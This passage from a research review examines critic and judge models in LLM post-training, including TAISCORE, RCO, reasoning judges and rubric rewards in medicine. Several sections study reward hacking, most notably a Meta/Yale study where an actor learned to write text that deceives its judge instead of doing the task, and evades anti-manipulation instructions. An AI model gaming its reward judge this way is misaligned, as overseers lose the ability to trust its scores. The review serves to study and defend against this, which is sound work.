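The test does not identify the reason. A critic trained with a smaller actor sees different mistakes in the drafts and learns what that actor can fix. Either difference could make its advice less useful to Qwen3-8B.

The argument for co-evolution is that the actor changes as it improves during training. On WritingBench, co-evolution scores 0.76 points higher than single-stage TAISCORE, but it also gives the actor new drafts and revisions to learn from in each round. Three rounds of actor training with a fixed critic would separate the effect of this new data from the effect of updating the critic, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

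Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, did run a test of this kind. Their method, ECHO, trains a critic and an actor together on tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments. Freezing the critic while the actor kept learning lowered the average score over four tasks by 8.3 points for a 4B model and 6.0 points for a 7B model. (The paper gives the first figure as 9.25, which doesn't match its task scores.) On the science tasks, the 4B actor scored 68.58 when trained with a frozen critic, compared with 79.14 when trained with ordinary GRPO and no critic. So outdated critiques can be worse than none, at least on tasks where the environment supplies a score.

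ECHO also gives its critic a larger reward for the same gain in score when the answer is already good. For a score that rises from s₀ to s₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is ln[(1.1 − s₀) ÷ (1.1 − s₁)]. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05. Without this adjustment, the 4B model's score fell by 3.3 points on the shopping task and 4.3 points on the science tasks.

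### How much depends on the judge

In the TAISCORE experiments, gpt-oss-120B scores the critiques and also selects the revisions used to train the actor. Other models, including GPT-4o-mini on HelloBench and GPT-4.1-mini on the research reports, score the final answers, so the gains are not just the result of one judge scoring its own choices highly.

Kim and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to score 800 critiques and their revisions, four for each of 200 prompts, with the same instructions. The two judges agreed on a top-scoring critique for 89.5% of prompts. Ties inflate this figure, because judges often give equal scores and the researchers counted any overlap between the two sets of top-scoring critiques. If each judge picked two joint winners at random, the sets would overlap 83% of the time, compared with 25% if each picked one. Kim and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred.

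Pairwise comparisons are easier to interpret. When both judges had a preference between two critiques, they preferred the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ranking is therefore not specific to gpt-oss-120B, but the judges disagreed on more than a fifth of these pairs.

The judges could agree and still be wrong, since language models can share errors. The test also used critiques from an untrained critic, so it doesn't show whether the judges would still agree after the critic had been trained on thousands of examples with rewards from gpt-oss-120B. The next section looks at judges whose scores a model is trained to raise.

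### Rewarding the critic by preference or agreement

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) proposed RCO, a method that scores a critique only by the revisions it leads to. The actor writes five revisions for each critique, and a judge compares each revision with the first draft twice, swapping the order to limit position bias. The critique's utility is the average of the ten verdicts, which count as 1 when the revision wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when it loses. For example, seven wins, two ties and one loss give a utility of 0.8.

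RCO then changes the probability of each critique according to its utility:

log(new probability ÷ old probability) = utility ÷ β − log Z

The constant β is 0.1, and Z is the average of exp(utility ÷ β) over four critiques of the same draft. If the utilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, log Z is about 8.18. The target for the first critique is then 9 − 8.18 = 0.82, which means making it about 2.3 times as probable. The target for the last critique is about 4% of its former probability. Adding the same amount to all four utilities leaves the targets unchanged, so RCO also cancels any improvement that all the critiques produce equally. RCO reduces the role of chance by using five revisions per critique, whereas TAISCORE uses one revision and a more detailed judgement.

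RCO worked better than training critics on a judge's preferences between critiques. With a LLaMA-3-8B critic trained by RCO, GPT-4 preferred the revision to the draft in 84.3% of cases, counting ties as half. The figure was 75.8% before training and 72.9% after training on preferences between critiques. It was 72.6% when actors revised their own drafts without a critic, so a high success rate for revisions is weak evidence that the critiques helped.

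A human study with 200 first drafts found a similar gap between how good a critique looks and how useful it is. On question answering, evaluators preferred the preference-trained critic's critiques to RCO's, 40.0% to 32.5%, but preferred the revisions that followed RCO's critiques, 47.5% to 37.5%. In dialogue, they preferred both the preference-trained critic's critiques and the revisions that followed them. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 58.5% to 63% of critique comparisons and 73.5% to 79.5% of revision comparisons, so even people may judge revisions more reliably than critiques.

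Yu and colleagues also trained the LLaMA-3-8B critic with six different judges. Five of them, with accuracies from 69.7% to 90.1% on a standard test of preference judgements, produced critics with similar results, between 82.6% and 84.7%. The sixth judge was only 54.2% accurate, and its critic reached 77.5%. RCO seems to work with a mediocre judge, but it collects the judge's verdicts before training begins, so the critic cannot probe the judge for weaknesses during training.

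Xi and colleagues adapted Critique-RL to news summaries by replacing the answer key with a reward model. The critic comments on a summary, suggests improvements and gives a score from 1 to 10. In the first stage, it earns a reward for matching the reward model's score:

agreement reward = max(0, 1 − |critic's score − reward model's score| ÷ δ)

δ is the largest error for which the critic still earns a reward. If δ were 4, a critic that gave a score of 7 when the reward model gave 6 would earn 0.75. The second stage adds the reward model's score for the revised summary. With this design, the critic can learn even when the actor uses its advice poorly.

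Training on 5,000 articles reduced the critic's average scoring error from 2.77 to 0.98 points. The summaries scored 19.69 without a critic, 19.94 with the untrained critic and 20.81 with the trained one. But the same reward model provided both the training signal and the test scores. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can learn what that model scores highly and help an actor produce it, but not that readers would prefer the summaries. TAISCORE's separate evaluators and human comparison are stronger evidence about what readers prefer.

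### When the actor doesn't use good feedback

All these methods depend on an actor that can use a critique. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this when the feedback is close to ideal. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer, and a full solution where one was available, and had it explain the actor's mistake without revealing the answer. The actors, which included Claude 3.7 and several Llama models, had up to ten attempts. The researchers used only closed tasks so that an unreliable judge wouldn't distort the results.

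Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy the researchers estimated was possible with the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25% below that level. Jiang and colleagues used o4-mini to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong. It attributed most of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, with the share ranging from 62.8% to 100% depending on the task and the version of the model. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. The failures had no clear link to the model's confidence or its familiarity with the subject.

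A critic trained with TAISCORE can adapt to such an actor by asking for changes that the actor can make. But if the actor fails at every ambitious revision, the critic gets more reward for suggesting smaller ones, even when the text needs a redesign. Instructing the judge to reward important problems limits this tendency, but Kim and colleagues don't measure whether their critics became less ambitious.

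Another option is to train the actor to use feedback. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with access to the solution guide a student model over several attempts, and rewarded the student for reaching the right answer. After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at solving hard mathematics problems with feedback. Training on mathematics also helped with programming and puzzles. The reward requires an answer key, so the method doesn't transfer directly to essays.

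The problem persists in newer models and on tasks that judges grade with rubrics. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models feedback after each failed attempt across seven benchmarks. Models that gave good first answers weren't always good at using feedback. On one programming benchmark, the best and worst models were 10.8 percentage points apart when they made five independent attempts, but 51.7 points apart when they received details of the failed tests between attempts. On an instruction-following benchmark, feedback narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7.

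Critiques tended to repair far more failed requirements when the critic could see the grading rubric, which TAISCORE's critics don't see. Some models resubmitted the same answer. Others fixed everything the feedback mentioned but broke requirements that the previous version had met. TAISCORE's targeted-improvement rating could miss this damage because it covers only the point that the critique raised. The judge's instructions call for a penalty if the revision gets worse, but the judge has no list of what the first draft got right.

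## Reasoning judges: what a model learns when a judge is its only reward

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tests whether judges stay reliable while a model is trained to raise the scores they give it. The model, called the actor, answers each request several times, a judge scores the answers, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. The experiments include no critiques or revisions.

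The study compares non-reasoning judges, which give a score immediately, with reasoning judges, which write out their thinking first. The most thorough judge in the study writes about 980 tokens of thinking on average. Reasoning judges do better on standard tests of judging, so they looked like a promising source of rewards for open-ended tasks.

### A large model as the standard

Following a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, Liu and colleagues treated the verdicts of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. The same model also served as the TAISCORE judge. It scored answers from a range of models on a scale of 0 to 9, mainly for how closely they followed the request, which produced about 164,000 training examples.

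The researchers then trained Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores. The non-reasoning judges ranged from 1.7B to 14B, but the reasoning judges stopped at 8B because they cost more to train and run. Non-reasoning judges learned only the scores. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the standard's written reasoning as well, a step called distillation, and then trained with GRPO on this reward:

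reward = 1 − (judge's score − standard's score)² ÷ 81

The divisor is 81, the square of the largest possible error (9 points). A judge that is 2 points off gets a reward of about 0.95, and one that is 6 points off gets about 0.56. Output without a valid score gets −1. The GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to produce well-formed output.

Each judge then served as the only reward for three actors: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The actors trained for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 new requests. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which allowed finer distinctions than whole numbers. If a judge gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the reward was 7.4. At different points in training, gpt-oss-120b scored the actors' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

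Using a model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard makes the comparison between judges fair, because every judge learns from the same model that later evaluates the actors. It can also score far more answers than people could. But it can't show what people would prefer. Any mistake gpt-oss-120b makes counts as correct, so a rising score shows only that gpt-oss-120b rates the answers more highly.

### Agreement before training and usefulness in training

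Before using the judges as rewards, Liu and colleagues measured their agreement with the standard on 738 ordinary answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Fine-tuning greatly improved agreement, raising the 14B non-reasoning judge from 41.7 to 87.8. Reasoning had generally helped the original Qwen3 models, but after fine-tuning the reasoning and non-reasoning judges had similar scores.

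They weren't close as rewards. The table compares each judge's agreement with what happened to the actors' scores under gpt-oss-120b.

| Judge | Reasons first? | Agreement with the standard | Actors' scores under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | no | 87.8 | fell after an early peak |
| 14B with rubrics | no | 89.7 | similar reward hacking |
| 4B, GRPO only | yes | 85.1 | similar reward hacking |
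| 8B, GRPO only | yes | 86.0 | similar reward hacking |
| 4B, distillation and GRPO | yes | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, distillation and GRPO | yes | 89.3 | high |

The judge with the highest agreement failed as a reward, while a judge with lower agreement and less than a third of its size produced high scores. The 8B judge trained only with GRPO and the 4B judge trained with distillation had almost identical agreement but opposite results.

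With non-reasoning judges, most actors eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the standard fell. With larger judges, the scores from the standard peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of a KL penalty, which discourages an actor from moving far from its original behaviour, with the 14B judge and the Llama actor. The same pattern appeared each time.

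With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the actors' scores rose under both the training judge and the standard. Scores under the standard improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed much faster. For actors trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge, scores under the standard fell, though less severely than for those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. Based on the scores alone, a reasoning judge of at least 4B seemed to solve the problem.

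### How the actor earned its scores

The researchers then read more than 100 answers from the Llama actor trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The actor had learned to write text that misled the judge about the quality of its response instead of doing what the user asked, and it did this consistently.

After seeing manipulation in preliminary runs, Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judge to look for attempts to manipulate the score and to treat them as very poor answers. They rewrote the instructions several times to target the new behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

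The deception also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answer with one from a baseline model, whereas the training judge scored answers one at a time. On the benchmark's 250 creative writing requests, the 8B Llama actor avoided the task and still scored 89.6%, which corresponds to beating the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about nine times in ten. It scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), and slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

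Transfer was uneven. The same actor scored 39.1% on the benchmark's 500 harder requests, many of them about software or mathematics, where the baseline was the stronger o3-mini. The actors trained from the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

### What the reasoning judges had learned

Several follow-up tests examined why the reasoning judges seemed to work better. Writing out reasoning was not enough to explain the difference, since the two judges trained only with GRPO also reasoned before scoring, yet their actors earned high scores only from the judges that trained them. Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning produced little improvement under the standard.

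More reasoning did help when it came from the standard, gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge on its short, medium and long reasoning, which averaged about 43, 200 and 980 tokens. Agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Actors trained with the short-reasoning judge reward-hacked the most. Those trained with the medium-reasoning judge did better, but on average not as well as those trained with the long-reasoning judge.

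The researchers had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each request and gave it to the 14B non-reasoning judge, both when training the judge and when using it to train the actor. The rubrics raised agreement by about 2 points but did not prevent reward hacking. They were apparently less useful than gpt-oss-120b's worked judgements.

Comparing answers in pairs made the deception more effective. The judge compared each answer with the others in its group, and the answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won. An 8B reasoning judge matched the standard's preference in 94.8% of test pairs, and a non-reasoning judge did so in 90.0%. The Llama actor trained with the reasoning judge also learned to deceive it. This actor scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, close to o3 on both. Without the benchmark's usual adjustment for style, its scores were 99.2% and 97.2%. Pairwise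 training took about six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

These results suggest that distillation passed on the standard's weaknesses along with its strengths. An actor that exploits a flaw found only in its training judge scores lower under the standard, which looks like ordinary reward hacking. But if the standard shares the flaw, exploiting it raises both scores, and the actor appears to have improved. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation directly, but it fits the failure of the judges trained without the standard's reasoning.

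### Why agreement was a poor guide

The agreement test used other models' answers, which were not written to fool these judges. Training changes the kind of answer a judge grades and can make a rare failure common.

Suppose a certain kind of text fools the judge and appears in one ordinary answer out of 1,000. A test of 738 answers has a 52% chance of containing at least one example, and one example would hardly affect the agreement figure. But the actor writes more than a million answers during 1,200 training steps with at least 1,024 answers each, so such text would appear over 1,000 times even if training didn't make it more common.

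GRPO then strongly reinforces each answer that fools the judge. If seven answers in a group of eight score 5 and the eighth fools the judge into giving a 9, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32. The deceptive answer gets an advantage of +2.65, while the others get −0.38. As the actor repeats the behaviour, most groups come to include answers that the judge scores wrongly.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also found that a judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of which weaknesses an actor would exploit. Their judges checked mathematics answers against a reference solution. Accuracy scored 0.379 as a predictor, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. In one comparison on hard problems, the actor exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The experiment used a single 1.5B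 actor, so it doesn't show that accurate judges are generally more vulnerable.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found contrasting evidence by training small actors on school mathematics with judges that saw no reference answer. With a 1.5B judge, a 1.5B actor's acceptance rate rose from 78% to 99% while its accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. With a 7B judge, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy ended at its starting level. Across 12 pairings of actor and judge, judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers later, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

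The type of error may explain the difference. Wang's judges mostly accepted fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, such as one that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Skill at spotting mistakes in normal answers should help with those, but it may not help with the text that the actors in the other two studies learned to produce, which was unlike anything in the original test.

Agreement also doesn't measure whether a judge's scores are useful to the training algorithm. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained actors on medical and scientific questions using judges that applied rubrics. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced better actors than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings weren't consistently more accurate. The ratings led to fewer ties, which GRPO can't learn from.

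### The case for reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges to match the standard, and they kept matching it in cases where the non-reasoning judges stopped, so the results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. With a standard that recognised the deception, the same method might have produced a useful reward. The slower gains in the first several hundred steps may also include real improvement, but the study has no human ratings to distinguish it from early deception.

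Even under a synthetic standard, reasoning judges haven't always had the advantage. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that think before answering with judges that give only an answer. The thinking judges did better on static tests, but the answer-only judges produced the stronger actor in seven of eight matched comparisons. The thinking judges in these comparisons were trained with GRPO. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges trained with GRPO but without the standard's reasoning also gave poor results, which may explain part of the conflict.

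That study's standard was itself a learned model, and high scores were again an incomplete measure of quality. In one setting, 94% of the best answer-only actor's outputs began with the same line. Users would soon tire of this opening, but a standard that scores each answer separately can't detect the repetition.

The order in which a judge writes its critique and verdict also affects the actor it trains. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that giving the verdict first produced the best actor in 12 of 16 settings, including ties. With a 3B judge, this order was best or joint best in all eight settings, and with a 20B judge in four of eight. They suggest that a weak judge that starts with the critique may write an inaccurate one and then base its verdict on it. So a written critique can make a judge's decision easier to inspect without making the decision better. In another rubric experiment,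 reported in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a classifier built on a 1.7B model produced a stronger actor than an 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts (0.643 to 0.594).

### What this means for critiques and revisions

Two judges that agree on ordinary text may both fail when a model is optimized against one of them. Liu and colleagues' training judge agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b, but an actor learned to deceive both. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training, also missed the problem. Evaluating with a held-out judge is still better than evaluating with the training judge, but it can't replace reading the trained model's answers.

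Adding critiques could hide the problem. If a judge gives an honest draft 5 points and a deceptive revision 9, the revision looks like a 4-point improvement. A reward for transitions would reinforce the revision, and a reward for useful critiques would reinforce whatever critique preceded it. When the judge also reads the critique, as in TAISCORE, the critic can also influence the score directly.

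There is no sign that the TAISCORE actor learned to deceive its judge, although the judge was the same model that Liu and colleagues' actor deceived. Human readers clearly preferred the TAISCORE actor's answers to the untrained actor's. This is stronger evidence than the agreement between gpt-oss-120b and Claude, because people read what the actor wrote after training. The TAISCORE actor also trained for much less time than Liu and colleagues' actor, and it learned from selected pairs of answers instead of responding to the judge's scores step by step.

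Using a judge's feedback for a single revision is less risky than training on its scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues had a judge suggest improvements to a frozen actor, and one revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The final grader was again gpt-oss-120b, so the size of these gains depends on its reliability. But the actor wasn't trained on any judge's scores, so it couldn't learn to deceive the grader.

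### Possible defences

Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on deceptive answers, updating the judges' instructions during training, and combining several judges, an approach the next section examines. Two later studies tried to correct the reward while the actor was still learning.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, worked on counselling replies and short stories. Their main reward came from a model that predicts human preferences as a number, without reasoning. Every five training steps, a large language model examined 32 recent answers for suspicious patterns that the reward model seemed to favour. It could then add a penalty to a list, and a smaller judge checked every new answer against that list:

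reward = preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Without penalties, the preference score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks declined. Almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The method raised the final creative writing score from 54.8 to 60.5 and the final counselling score from 3.37 to 3.80, and it also raised the best scores reached during training. However, it can penalise only problems that the larger model recognises. In Liu and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b missed the deception even with instructions aimed directly at it.

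A critic can also help the judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, one Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker, frozen judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gained by exposing errors that the judge might otherwise miss.

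Adding the critic raised the peak accuracy of the judge's verdicts from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer than it did without the critic. For open-ended tasks, this matters more than the higher peak, because without an answer key researchers can't tell when to stop training before accuracy declines.

In early runs, the critic's critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left less room for detailed objections. The study used problems with known answers to measure the judge's errors, so it is uncertain whether the same balance would hold for essays, where a critic can always find something to dispute.

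## Rubric rewards in medicine and science: where the score and the quality part

A rubric reward combines separate verdicts on criteria written for each question, whereas most of the judges in the last section gave each answer a single overall score. Rubrics suit medicine and science because experts can often list what a good answer should contain, even when many answers would be acceptable.

Researchers first used such lists mainly to evaluate models. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them as rewards in reinforcement learning.

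### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a pitfall it should avoid. The judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of pitfalls avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

The formula ignores minus signs, so the result lies between 0 and 1. An answer key is a rubric with a single criterion.

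One of the published medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives a total need of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the reference answer is only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky.

Suppose one answer calculates 780 mEq from the patient's figures and recommends giving all of it, with no warning. A second answer recommends about 150 mEq and explains the risk, but shows no calculation.

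| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | no | yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 3 | first half only | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | yes | no |
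| Explains what the base deficit indicates | 2 | no | no |
| Pitfall: full dose with no mention of the risk | −1 | yes | no |

A strict judge scores the full-dose answer 8/23 (0.35) and the cautious answer 10/23 (0.43). If the judge accepts the half-met criterion, the full-dose answer rises to 0.48, so a single lenient verdict is enough to make training favour the more dangerous advice.

The weights also affect the result. Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. With those weights, the cautious answer still scores higher under the lenient judge, 0.49 to 0.45.

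### The first results

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions, guided by reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge marked each criterion, and the formula above turned the marks into a reward. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The second version worked better overall.

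The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than a model trained on overall scores that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain there may come from grading errors that the actor had learned to exploit. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more reliable evidence because those answers are checked against an answer key.

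In another experiment on HealthBench, the actor scored 23.9% after training without rubrics or reference answers. It scored 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer, 35.9% when the model did see one, and 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics. In a separate comparison, the actor scored 37.2% whether or not the model-written rubrics included pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models struggle to anticipate the mistakes an actor will make.

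### Verifier failure: credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

A high rubric score can be misleading because the judge applied the rubric wrongly or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed a study to separate these two problems. They call the first verifier failure, because a judge that checks criteria is also called a verifier.

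They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of field (medicine or science) and sole judge (GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from how the judges apply the rubric.

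Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The table also gives each judge's record on the untrained actor's answers.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
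| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected nearly two-thirds of the credits the actor was newly receiving. The panel's score for this actor rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. Actors with 14B and 32B parameters showed a similar rise in rejected credits, so the problem wasn't limited to small models.

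On HealthBench, used as an outside check, the actor trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The paper gives the loss as 25%, which doesn't match its table of scores. The actor trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe 53,447 wrong credits and a smaller model to sort them. Three kinds of error were about equally common:

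- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them, like the half-met criterion in the bicarbonate example.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. It might treat a recommendation of 150 mEq as an explanation of why the first dose is partial.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as a general remark about careful dosing in place of the required dose.

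GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and changed little during training. The actor seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often instead of moving on to new ones.

### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel members' range.

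There is therefore good evidence that the panel is more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, but not that it is more accurate than gpt-oss-120b. Some of the credits it rejected in the gpt-oss-120b runs may have been right. The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, which hadn't been trained against any of these judges. Liu and colleagues' judge study showed that agreement on ordinary answers can hide errors that appear only after training.

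Consulting three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the actor's prompt, sampled answers and calculated:

gap = average per token of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)]

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the actor's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it. Across the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. Researchers could therefore decide when to stop training by using the gap rather than the training judge's score, which kept rising.

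This test also showed that the actor could score well before training if its prompt included the rubric. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science with the rubric, compared with 0.25 and 0.30 without it. Training never brought the actor up to the higher scores without the rubric. Many of its low marks probably came about because it wasn't given the points the rubric covered.

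### Rubric failure: a good score for a worse answer

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 questions to compare the original model with the medical actor trained under gpt-oss-120b. The three panel models judged the answers once with the rubric and once without it.

The judges preferred the trained actor's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The ratings below are from the judges without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

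| Quality | Original model | Trained actor |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In science, judges without a rubric preferred the actor trained with gpt-oss-120b to its original model in only 37.6% of comparisons. Overall quality fell less with a better training judge. It dropped by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science after training with gpt-oss-120b, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 after training with GPT-4o-mini.

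Mahmoud and colleagues trace the remaining problem to what the rubrics reward. About 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. It is easy to list the facts an answer should mention, but hard to list every way it could be misleading or bloated.

Training changed the answers accordingly. The share of inclusion criteria that the actor met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

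Longer answers also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of inclusion criteria met. The actor may have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, so it penalises a long answer even when its error rate is no higher.

The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either. Their instructions told them to rate conciseness and to mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong, which nearly describes the trained actor's style. The reversal from 85.8% to 78.4% shows that the two sets of instructions reward different qualities. Only ratings from doctors or patients would show how much worse the longer answers are for readers.

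The same pattern was weaker on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points. The physicians' rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding unwanted content, but the questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much a more balanced rubric would help.

A rubric of this kind would also distort the reward for a critique. Adding a missing fact that the critique points out can satisfy another criterion, but cutting padding usually doesn't raise the score. A critic trained on gains in the rubric score would therefore probably learn to suggest additions, and each round of revision would make the answer longer.

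### Why optimization finds the bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

As the ReCrit section explained, the actor learns no habit from noise, but bias rewards the same kind of text every time, so training keeps reinforcing that kind of text. In this account, reward hacking occurs when the bias term rises on average while true quality stays level or falls.

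Normally, nobody can observe these parts separately. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias to an ordinary rubric judge:

biased score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer contained a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and HealthBench. Reward hacking developed in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

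When hacking began depended on how often the feature already appeared in good answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.02 for blessings (hacking began at step 68), 0.91 for the chosen words (step 91) and 0.57 for self-praise (step 460). The order was the same in the instruction-following runs. A feature that often accompanies good work spreads along with it, so real improvement early in training can help the actor find a bias.

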